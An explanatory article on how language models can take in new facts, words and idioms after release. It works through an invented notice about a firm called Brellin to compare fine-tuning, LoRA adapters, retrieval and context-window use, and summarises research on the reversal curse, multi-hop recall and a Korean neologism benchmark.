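# How AI systems can learn from new text after deployment without full retraining

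## How a language model holds knowledge and why it goes out of date

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program can predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents fairly well. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, and release it. The numbers normally stay fixed after release, so the model goes out of date as companies appoint new heads, people coin words, and laws lapse. Learning from new text after deployment means using new text to make the released system less out of date, without training a model again from the start.

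An invented passage makes a convenient test case, since no model can have met it in training:

> Ines Okoye replaced Paul Reiss as head of Brellin in March. Its engineers call a brief power dip a "glimp", and a manager who puts off a decision is said to "feed the heron".

It contains a new word, a new idiom and a fact that replaces an older one. Suppose Brellin is an engineering firm, and many older documents of the kind a model trains on name Paul Reiss as its head.

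### Tokens, embeddings and weights

Before a model can process the passage, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, a mathematical review by Krishnamurthy (2026), puts the usual length of that list at 50,000 to 100,000 entries. Common words such as "the" have their own entries, as do fragments such as "re" and "pre". The list stays the same when new words enter the language, so "glimp" would be split into two or three fragments, perhaps "gl" and "imp", each of which the model has processed many times as part of other words.

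Every token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. In Llama-3, a model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 410 million numbers for its embeddings alone. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and blends the earlier tokens' numbers into the current token's in proportion to those scores. This is how "Its" in the second sentence of the passage can carry information about "Brellin" in the first. A final calculation turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

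A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and uses to calculate its output. They include the embeddings, the matrices in every layer and the matrix that produces the final probabilities. The model holds the fact that Paul Reiss runs Brellin only in the sense that, after the words "Brellin is run by", the whole calculation gives "Paul" a high probability. The weights contain no separate entry that states this fact.

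### One step of training

Training needs a measure of error, and for language models the measure is the next-token loss. At a single position in a text it is

loss = −log p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Take a model that has read the old documents. After "Brellin has been run by" it might give "Paul" a probability of 0.6 and "Ines" 0.001. The passage continues with "Ines", so the loss there is −log 0.001, or about 6.9 with natural logarithms. Had the model given "Ines" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models can go on learning, write the training objective as the average of this quantity over all the positions in a text.

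Krishnamurthy illustrates one training step with code from nanoGPT, a small teaching program. The program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally, it moves each weight a small distance in the direction opposite its gradient. A weight of 0.5200 with a gradient of 0.3 and a step size of 0.001 becomes 0.5197. Practical optimizers rescale these steps but follow the same idea. Developers repeat the step over a collection of text that Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens.

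The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true or still true. Training on an old article that names Reiss and on a new notice that names Okoye pushes the same weights in opposite directions, and many other old texts also name Reiss. Each weight also contributes to a vast number of predictions, so a training step that makes "Ines" more likely after "Brellin" shifts other outputs, including some that have nothing to do with the firm. In bad cases the result is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through training on something new.

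### The context window and the knowledge cutoff

A model can also use text without any change to its weights. The context window is the text available to a model while it produces an answer. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the answer so far. Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as a typical size, and some commercial models accept several times that. If a user pastes the Brellin passage into the window and asks who runs the firm, a capable model will answer "Ines Okoye" because attention can draw directly on the passage. In a new conversation without the passage, the same model will again answer "Paul Reiss".

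A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds nothing. Models have a cutoff because developers typically train them once, as *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) notes. The data also covers the months just before the cutoff less fully, because people go on writing about an event for years. A collection that ends in January, for example, holds much less about the previous December than one that ends a few years later.

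A model with a January cutoff would have trouble with each part of the passage for a different reason. "Glimp" looks unfamiliar, so the model might say that it does not recognise the word, or guess its meaning from the sound. "Feed the heron" does not look new, because its words and literal meaning are familiar. The change of leadership is the worst case, because the weights already support an answer that used to be right, and nothing in the question "Who runs Brellin?" indicates that the answer has changed.

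### Why developers do not start again

Developers could replace an out-of-date model with one trained from scratch on newer data, but Chen and colleagues judge this too expensive to do often, and the available figures support this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. The estimate multiplies 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The hours are based on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty. The trend is clearer than any single figure. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

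Half a billion dollars covers only the run that produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of such runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. A developer that only wanted to update a model's knowledge could reuse an existing recipe and skip most of those experiments, so the cost of the final run is a better estimate of what the update would cost.

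Full retraining still costs far too much to do often. Repeating a run of Grok 4's size every week would cost about $25 billion a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Retraining is also slow. Even 200,000 H100 chips running around the clock would need seven weeks to complete the 246 million chip-hours, and the finished model would already be out of date.

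In practice, developers combine two slower and cheaper methods. Every so often they release a new version with a later cutoff, trained either from scratch or from existing weights, though they seldom disclose which. Between releases they rely on the context window. The product around the model searches the web or the user's own documents and places what it finds before the question, a technique called retrieval. A user who asks such a product about Brellin may well get the right name, even though the model's weights still make the wrong one more likely without the retrieved text.

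### Training a little more

Much of the research on updating models studies a middle course, in which the developer starts from the trained weights and takes more gradient steps. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset, often pairs of a question and a good answer, such as "Who runs Brellin?" with "Ines Okoye". Continued pretraining trains it further on plain text with the original next-token objective, so the Brellin passage could be used unchanged. Chen and colleagues consider continued pretraining a more practical way to refresh a model's facts than starting over, with forgetting as the main risk.

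Either kind of training can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the developer with a full-sized new copy for each update. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both costs. It trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 in total, about 0.8% as many as W. A full model has many such matrices, and a developer can add adapters to all or some of them.

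The saving comes from limiting how the adapter can change the matrix's output. A reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the matrix to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the adapter can shift the output in only 16 independent directions, whatever the text. Developers usually start B at zero so that the model at first behaves exactly as it did before, and they can undo the whole update by removing the adapter. While the adapter is attached, though, every input passes through W′, including questions unrelated to Brellin, so the model's answers to those questions may change even though W is frozen.

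### The four jobs of a reading module

A system that learns by reading has a reading module, which takes in new text and makes its content available for later use. The module chooses what to read, represents it, stores it and checks the result. Gradient steps and adapters are ways to do the storing. The model itself or ordinary software around it can do each of these jobs.

| Job | Inside the model | In software around it |
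|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The model judges whether the Brellin notice contains anything new to it | A rule collects every notice from a list of trusted sites |
| Representing | The layers turn the passage into internal numbers, or the model rewrites it as questions and answers | A program files the passage as dated text, or as a record: Brellin, head, Okoye, from March |
| Storing | Training changes the weights or an adapter | A database keeps the text or the record |
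| Checking | The model compares the passage with what it would otherwise have answered | A test program puts fixed questions to the system before and after the update |

Real systems combine approaches from different columns. A company might use a script to gather its memos each night, use a model to turn them into questions and answers, train an adapter on the result, and run a test program to determine whether the new adapter is deployed by morning. A search-based assistant stores nearly all new information outside the model and may check only the ranking of its search results.

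The choice of method often depends on whether the user can change the model's weights. People who use a model only through a company's paid service cannot, and Wang and colleagues, comparing the main families of methods, list retrieval as the only one that works in that case. They also rate retrieval as giving precise control and needing little computation. They rate continued training poorly on both, but find that it can handle large bodies of text and consider it the only family suitable for teaching a model a whole new language.

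### What learning the passage would amount to

A person who had read and understood the Brellin notice could do much more than repeat it, and it is fair to hold a machine to the same standard.

After the change of leadership, the system should name Ines Okoye when a user asks who runs Brellin, and address the letter to her when a user wants to write to the head of the firm. It should also answer Brellin when asked which firm Okoye runs. The older fact is still useful because Reiss is probably the answer to who was in charge the February before, and a document from that time that calls him the head is still correct.

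The system needs to understand the new word and be able to use it. If it reads "two glimps last night reset the pumps", it should infer that the power dipped briefly twice and that this made the pumps restart. It should be able to write such a sentence itself for a Brellin engineer, with the correct plural. It should not call a six-hour blackout a glimp, and "brief power dip" would be better in a letter to an outside customer.

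A system that has learned the idiom should interpret "she has been feeding the heron on the supplier contract since June" as meaning that a manager is stalling, even though the verb has changed form and the sentence doesn't mention a decision. It should still interpret a wildlife park's message about who feeds the heron on Sundays as being about a bird.

The passage also leaves out the year, why Reiss left, and whether people outside Brellin use either expression. A system that had read it well would answer questions about these by saying that it does not know.

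## The difference between reciting a text and being able to use it

A model can reproduce the Brellin notice word for word and still answer "Paul Reiss" when a user asks who runs the firm. To find out whether it has learned the fact, testers need questions that go beyond the wording of the text. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, who wrote invented facts into a model one after another, tested each fact with five kinds of question. For the change of leadership at Brellin, the five could look like this:

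| Kind | What the system has to do | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | State the fact | Who runs Brellin? | Ines Okoye |
| Paraphrase | State it when the question uses other words | Who took over Paul Reiss's job at Brellin? | Ines Okoye |
| Application | Act on the fact | A supplier needs the head of Brellin to sign a contract. Whose name goes under the signature line? | Ines Okoye |
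| Composition | Combine the fact with other knowledge | In an alphabetical list of surnames, does the head of Brellin come before or after Louis Pasteur? | Before |
| Contrast with a former belief | Give up the old answer | An older article calls Paul Reiss the head of Brellin. Is that still right? | No, Ines Okoye replaced him in March |

A system has learned the fact if it answers all five kinds of question correctly in a new conversation without the passage, and could not do so before it read the passage. Testers need several questions of each kind because some are easy to guess. The Pasteur question has only two possible answers, but it does distinguish the new fact from the old one, because a model that still relied on Reiss would answer "after".

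O'Neill and colleagues grade every answer twice. Strict grading requires exactly what the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepts any answer that contains the fact. "Ines Okoye is the head of Brellin" would pass lenient grading as a reply to the Pasteur question but fail strict grading. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can state a fact it cannot use.

### What training on a sentence rewards

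Training on plain text rewards something narrower than answering these questions. If each word is one token, the probability that a model gives to the first sentence of the notice is a product:

p(Ines) × p(Okoye | Ines) × … × p(Brellin | Ines Okoye replaced Paul Reiss as head of) × …

The bar means "given the preceding words". Each training step raises the probabilities in the product. To answer "Who runs Brellin?", the model needs a high value for p(Ines | Who runs Brellin?), which is not in the product. The loss doesn't require this probability to rise, but it may rise anyway, because the same weights produce all these probabilities and the model has been trained on many other facts in several wordings.

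### The biography experiments

This effect is hard to measure with real facts because a model's training data may already contain the test questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a six-sentence biography that gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, with about 50 possible templates for each sentence. They trained small models on the biographies from scratch, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them with the same questions about the other half. The models had been trained on the second group's biographies but not on any questions about them.

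During training, the models predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. On the questions about the second half, models that had read one fixed biography per person averaged 9.7%. More than half of even that score came from birth dates, which always followed directly after the name. Size and repetition did not help much, as a model with 682 million weights that went through the biographies 1,350 times also failed. The variety of the text mattered far more:

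| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To explain the pattern, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the attributes off the model's internal numbers at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, including the birth date and the university, so the person's name alone was not enough to retrieve it. When the model had trained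 on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly from the name alone, before the text had mentioned any of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li also succeeded when they mixed the questions about the first half into training from the start, reaching 86.6% accuracy on the second half even with one biography per person. They compare this to studying to pass a test, because the models first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

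These experiments date from 2023 and used small models trained almost entirely on biographies. Models with broad pretraining learn more from a single sentence. When O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the same statement of a fact repeatedly, the models did well on recall and paraphrase, but lenient scores exceeded strict ones by 26 to 28 percentage points. The models were instead weak at application, composition and contrast. Training on varied restatements remains the main remedy.

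### When facts become usable during training

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used similar biographies to follow the process over time. In this study, a fact counts as known only if the model can produce it in a wording it was not trained on for that person. For each attribute, a person's training biographies used 20 of 25 templates, and the tests used the other five.

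The main model, with about 44 million weights, learned in three stages. It first learned which answers are plausible, such as the name of a large city after "was born in". Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model with no information about any individual. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. The model began to link particular people to particular attributes only after the plateau.

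During the plateau, the model gradually gave more attention to the tokens of the person's name when predicting an attribute, which allowed training to use errors in the answer to correct the weights that process the name. Zucchet and colleagues checked this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns taken from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

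A released model has already formed such connections, so it should not need to repeat the whole sequence to learn about Okoye. Zucchet and colleagues changed the population at intervals during training and found that new people became easier to learn as training went on. But confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people appeared at the same time as correct answers about familiar ones. A model might therefore name a head for a firm it has never read about, which is one reason to test it before the update as well as after. Fine-tuning on new people also quickly damaged what the model had learned about the old ones.

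### Facts that work in one direction

The biography tests measured whether a model could recall an attribute when given a name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) also tested whether it could recall the name from a description. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented celebrities, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name came first in every paraphrase of some facts, and the description came first in every paraphrase of the others.

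The model then had to name a person from a description. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, was right 96.7% of the time if the training text had put the description first. If the text had put the name first, the model was right 0.0% of the time and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. For these people, it could go from name to description with 50.0% accuracy. Larger datasets and different training settings did not help it go from description to name.

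Berglund and colleagues found a similar imbalance for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. Base models from the Llama-1 family, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

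The Brellin notice starts with Ines Okoye and ends with the firm. Training a model on that sentence alone gives it practice in producing "Brellin" from "Ines Okoye" but none in the reverse, which it needs to answer "Who runs Brellin?"

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair reversal test has to use a valid reversal. If Okoye heads Brellin, then Brellin has Okoye as its head, but it does not follow that Brellin heads Okoye. A test that only swaps the names can therefore give a model credit for a mistake.

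Later work has narrowed down the cause, but the problem remains. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found accuracy near 0% on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training of Google's Gemma-3 4B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) rules out the idea that models fail to grasp inverse relations. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions, which points to left-to-right prediction as the cause.

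Most remedies make the model practise the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Coda-Forno and colleagues hid parts of a sentence and had the model restore them. On the celebrity facts, this gave 86.4% accuracy with BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and 45.0% with Gemma. When they never hid the name, accuracy fell back to 0%. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached 50% on reversal tasks with a billion-weight model by changing only its training data.

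A model that passes such a test may still store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of the two and found them far apart, though their analysis could have missed a more complicated link. If the two are stored separately, a later correction could change one and leave the other out of date.

### Combining a new fact with an old one

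To answer the Pasteur question, the model must internally get from "the head of Brellin" to "Okoye", and then from "Okoye" to a place in the alphabet. A second part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), on manipulating knowledge, started from the same biographies and the same contrast between 9.7% and 96.6% on direct questions. O'Neill and colleagues cite it among the evidence that models can recite facts from their weights but still fail to combine or otherwise manipulate them.

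Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in newer models in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on questions about single facts. They then tested the models on questions that required chaining facts together. For example, if one fact linked a tissue to a gene and another linked that gene to a drug, the test asked which drug targets the gene found in that tissue. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the chained questions. When they only had to find an answer that two facts had in common, they were correct 77% to 98% of the time.

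The model often contained the information it needed, but in the wrong layer. Dai and colleagues copied the internal numbers for the entity in the question from one layer into another and let the calculation continue. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Accuracy for the Qwen model with 7 billion weights rose from 12% to 50% on the biomedical facts. Because the copying added no new information, missing facts alone can't explain the original failure. These figures are an upper bound because the researchers picked the best layers after seeing the results.

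Their explanation is that fine-tuning puts a new fact wherever it reduces the loss most easily, often in very early or very late layers, while multi-step reasoning mainly uses the middle ones. Once the model can recite the fact, the loss is close to zero and further training barely changes the model. In the Pasteur case, "Okoye" might become available only after the layers that could have compared the surnames have run. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Two-step answers improved after extra training taught the upper layers to work from internal representations of single facts, even though the training contained no two-step examples.

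Training on ordinary text alone does not seem to be enough for a model to use what the text says. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compared methods on three models with 7 billion weights each, using a standard science test and more than 10,000 multi-step questions about events of 2024. Continued pretraining brought only limited gains over the original models, while supervised fine-tuning had the highest overall accuracy.

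### The same text in the prompt and in the weights

Models can often do all of this with a text in their context window. Berglund and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when it appeared there. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) followed up on this observation with a controlled comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a training set or placed all or a large part of that set in its context window.

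On the reversal curse data (3,600 training examples), the model scored near the maximum with the text in its context window and near zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce during training, regardless of the question.

The context window's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on other datasets. With 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), each repeated in ten training examples, the context window still gave better results on reversals. On 69 short logical arguments, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", fine-tuning did better than chance, and the context window did much better than fine-tuning. The largest dataset described 110 invented categories in 2,200 short documents. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this dataset, probably because other facts in the documents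 pointed to the same answer. With either method, questions about a category were hard if the model had read only one fact about it.

The comparison has limits. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one family of models, and a smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tasks with the context window than with fine-tuning. The context window was also considerably less effective when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names, which is relevant to a passage containing a word like "glimp".

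Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found the same gap with material closer to the Brellin notice. They wrote 75 plausible but invented news items, 15 each in mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, with five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each item. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

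Park and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Models with at least 3 billion weights answered well when the news item was in the prompt and poorly after fine-tuning on it. The two smallest did poorly both ways. The published comparison uses the best point in each training run, which favors fine-tuning. At fixed stopping points, accuracy after plain fine-tuning almost always fell to zero. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so those models had probably stopped answering in the required form, and the zero scores should not count as a measure of what they had learned.

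In the same experiments, fine-tuning on questions and answers about the news worked much better than fine-tuning on the news alone, but almost all of the benefit vanished when each training example began with the news item. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. The model can already predict the answer from the news item, so the loss is small and the weights hardly change. A long report that announces Okoye's appointment in its first line and then discusses the consequences could have the same problem.

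### Hard cases for the definition

A model that completes "Ines Okoye replaced Paul Reiss as head of" with "Brellin" but fails every question in the table has stored the sentence without learning the fact. The right prompt might still retrieve the fact, but in the biography experiments, the prompt that retrieved a person's employer had to include much of the biography that came before it, and a user who already had that text would have little reason to ask the model.

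A model might also put Okoye's name on the contract but answer "Paul Reiss" when asked directly. It would pass the application test and fail recall, which is possible because the two requests lead to different calculations. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, which affects what they do without taking the form of an explicit rule. That seems to describe the contract case reasonably well. The model has learned part of the fact, and separate scores for the five kinds of question describe its state better than a single pass or fail.

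*Inside-Out* (2025) describes information that is even harder to get at. It collected 1,000 answers per question from a model and trained a classifier to recognise correct ones from the model's internal numbers. The classifier ranked the answers more accurately than standard methods based on the model's output probabilities. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Information that only such a classifier can extract may help researchers repair a model, but it does not count as learning here because the system cannot use it to answer questions.

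The last case is a system that looks the passage up. If someone removes the stored notice, the model answers "Paul Reiss" again, so the model itself has learned nothing, but the system as a whole has learned the fact if its reading module saved the notice and can find it again without the user's help. The results of Lampinen and Park suggest that a capable model will often make better use of the notice in its context window than in its weights. *Latent learning* (2025) makes a related argument that episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences, may allow more flexible reuse of what happened, while slower learning stays closer to the task in which it took place. The system still fails if its search misses the notice, which is a real risk when the question never mentions Brellin, for example when a user asks which suppliers have a new head this year.

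## Learning new words and idioms

To use the Brellin notice, a system also has to work out what "glimp" and "feed the heron" mean. Computer programs learned words and idioms from text decades before language models existed, and their methods show what the task involves.

### Two early programs

Richard Granger recalls in *Scruffy Text Understanding* (1982) that his 1977 program FOUL-UP was the first that could work out the meaning of an unknown word while reading. It worked alongside SAM, a program that read stories using scripts, which are hand-written descriptions of how familiar kinds of events usually unfold.

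One newspaper report described a car that swerved off Route 69 and "struck an embankment". SAM had no dictionary entry for "embankment", but its grammar component predicted a noun there, and its script for car accidents predicted that the vehicle would hit a physical object that acted as an obstruction. FOUL-UP turned these predictions into a new entry that defined "embankment" as a noun for a physical object that acts as an obstruction in vehicle accidents. SAM used the entry whenever the word appeared again in this kind of story.

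The entry contained only what the script had already predicted. A tree or a parked lorry would have received the same definition, which would not help with a story about building a railway. When no script applied, FOUL-UP could not define the word. To learn "glimp" from "two glimps last night reset the pumps", it would have needed a script for faults in pumping stations. Rapaport and Kibby, who studied how readers learn vocabulary from context, describe a related weakness in most programs for the task, which assume that the learner already has the concept and only has to attach the new word to it.

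*The Self-Extending Phrasal Lexicon* (Zernik and Dyer, 1987) describes RINA, a program that learned idioms from examples that a user typed. In one session, the user wrote that Al Capone went on trial and that the judge threw the book at him. RINA's lexicon contained "throw" and "book" but not the idiom, so it first interpreted the phrase literally. It rejected this meaning because hurling a book served none of the goals people have in a trial.

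RINA then identified which words belonged to the idiom. The judge and Capone were characters in the story, so RINA replaced them with variables. The story had not mentioned a book, so "the book" became a fixed part of the phrase. If the story had described the judge holding a tax law book, RINA would have treated the book as an ordinary object.

For the meaning, RINA searched its trial script for an event that fitted. The word "at" was a useful clue because throwing something at a person suggests conflict, while throwing it to them suggests cooperation. Zernik and Dyer found that people learning English relied on the same clue. When the sentence said that the judge threw the book "to" Capone, they guessed that he had let him off. RINA settled on punishment and stored an entry with three parts:

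- **Pattern:** X throws the book at Y.
- **Situation:** X is a judge and Y is a defendant.
- **Meaning:** X punishes Y.

A later example about a professor and a student who cheated led RINA to widen the situation to any X with authority over Y.

RINA's lexicon held just over 200 phrases, its grammar covered only fragments of English, and its conversations were limited to a few examples. It also needed a teacher to correct its mistakes. *A Computational Theory of Vocabulary* describes a later system with the harder goal of learning words while reading, without asking anyone. Zernik and Dyer left open how to stop a single odd or incorrect use from spoiling what a program had already learned. A similar problem became notorious in 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up abusive language from its users.

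### How a current model reads "glimp"

A current language model can interpret "glimp" without a script. It has to get the meaning from the surrounding text, because fragments such as "gl" and "imp" have nothing to do with electricity. In the notice, the words "call a brief power dip a" come just before "glimp". As the model processes "imp", attention brings in information from "gl" and those earlier words, and the numbers for "imp" come to represent something like a short drop in power. When a later sentence in the same context window mentions a glimp, the model can use attention to draw on the definition.

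The model can also infer part of a new word's meaning without a definition. In "two glimps last night reset the pumps", the number and the plural ending suggest a countable thing, "last night" suggests an event, and "pumps" suggests that it affects electrical equipment. Most of this evidence comes after the new word. A model that works from left to right cannot revise the numbers it has already computed for an earlier token, so it combines the evidence at later tokens. The meaning is still uncertain, because either a power surge or a software fault could reset a pump.

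A model can misinterpret a new word because part of it looks familiar. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) trained models to translate several languages with few written texts, including Tuatschin, a variety of Romansh. The models sometimes translated the word for June as "weeder" because it shares a stem with *zarclar*, "to weed". A model given "glimp" without a definition might interpret it as "glimpse" for the same reason.

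### Why "feed the heron" is harder

An idiom like "feed the heron" looks like ordinary English, so a system may take it literally and never detect the error. RINA checked whether the literal meaning made sense in the story. This check would flag "she has been feeding the heron on the supplier contract since June", because the literal meaning doesn't fit with a contract, but it would miss "our manager is feeding the heron again", which makes sense as a sentence about a bird.

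Even if a system suspects that a phrase is an idiom, it can't work out the meaning from the individual words. Zernik and Dyer call such phrases non-productive and argue that each needs its own entry in the lexicon. If "feeding a heron" means putting off a decision, a reader could just as reasonably guess that it means bribing an official or wasting money. The system needs a definition or several examples that make the meaning clear.

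The system also has to learn how far the phrase can vary. "Fed the heron" and "feeding the heron" should keep the special meaning, while "fed two herons" probably should not. It must also keep the literal meaning for messages from the wildlife park. RINA kept the meanings apart by storing the situation where each applied. A language model has no such entry and must use the context to tell them apart each time.

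### Korean words from before and after the cutoff

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested how 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026 handle new Korean words. Their software searched 12.8 million documents, including news articles, chats and video comments, as well as a large set of search results. It ranked the candidates, and language models checked the highest-ranked ones against dated examples of use. The resulting list has 4,271 new words and phrases, each with the year of its first known use. A human checker confirmed 95.5% of a sample of 200 items that the software had accepted.

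Kim and colleagues used the dates to score each model separately on words from before and after its own cutoff. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for 13 proprietary models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and eight open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion weights.

| Task | Proprietary, before cutoff | Proprietary, after cutoff | Open-weight, before cutoff | Open-weight, after cutoff |
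|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word, with no context | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Define the word, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Choose the word that fits a gap in a sentence | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |
| Identify how people formed the word | 53.9 | 48.5 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Identify how people formed it, given its definition | 57.2 | 59.3 | 25.1 | 31.1 |

Proprietary models could define only 11.1% of the later words without context. Some of these words probably had parts that hinted at their meaning, and others may already have been in the training data, since a word can circulate before its first recorded use. Providing one example sentence raised the share by about 20 percentage points, which still left more than two thirds of the later words undefined.

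The gain varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 11.2% to 41.8% on later words, and Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, rose from 1.2% to 26.4%. A model may therefore be fairly good at inferring the meaning of a word it has never encountered.

Kim and colleagues also tracked the scores of five models year by year. Each model could define only 13% to 30% of the words that first appeared in its cutoff year, whatever its overall ability. This is consistent with training data containing little text about the last months before a cutoff. Web search reduced the gap in scores between older and newer words but did not close it.

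#### Why the multiple-choice scores are so high

A model can choose the right word for a gap without knowing what the word means. In the Korean test, the model had four options: the correct word, another new word formed in the same way, a candidate that the software had rejected as a new word, and a near-synonym that did not fit the sentence. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

An English version might use the sentence "The lights flickered but stayed on, and the ____ reset the pumps", with "glimp" and "blackout" among the options. A model could rule out "blackout" because the lights stayed on. If it had also learned the other two words, it could choose "glimp" by elimination.

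The results suggest that models can often use a word they cannot define, since they put such words in the right gap 85.9% of the time. After seeing one example sentence, they could define only 39.8% of these words if they came from before the cutoff and 25.8% if they came from after it. Part of the difference between filling gaps and defining words comes from grading. A second model marked each definition as exact, partial or wrong, and only exact definitions counted. That grader agreed with a human rater on 81% of a sample.

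#### How a word's form affects learning

Given only the word, the proprietary models correctly defined 37% of new words from institutions and 27% of new colloquial words. Two thirds of the institutional words were strings of nouns whose parts indicated the meaning, such as a phrase for economically inactive young people. Half of the colloquial words were blends or abbreviations, such as *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words. Context helped most with words whose form revealed little about their meaning. An example sentence added 13 points for the institutional words and at least 20 for the others.

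Giving the proprietary models a correct definition improved their analysis of how words were formed by 10.8 points for words from after the cutoff, but by only 3.3 points for words from before it. Kim and colleagues think that a model's existing analysis of a word is hard to correct.

They also asked the models to coin words. Given the parts of a real new word, a single model combined them by the same method as Korean speakers 82% of the time, but it seldom produced exactly the same word. When four copies of a model discussed a situation that had led people to coin a word, the names they agreed on followed the human method only 48% of the time, and they abbreviated more than people did. The group experiment covered only 25 situations, and its instructions influenced the results. Without a social setting or a reminder that words can be formed, the groups coined a name in only 8% to 24% of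 sessions.

The scores are weak evidence of how well the models would handle "feed the heron". Many of the new multiword phrases on the list are easy to understand from their parts, and the list leaves out new meanings of existing words because those meanings are hard to date.

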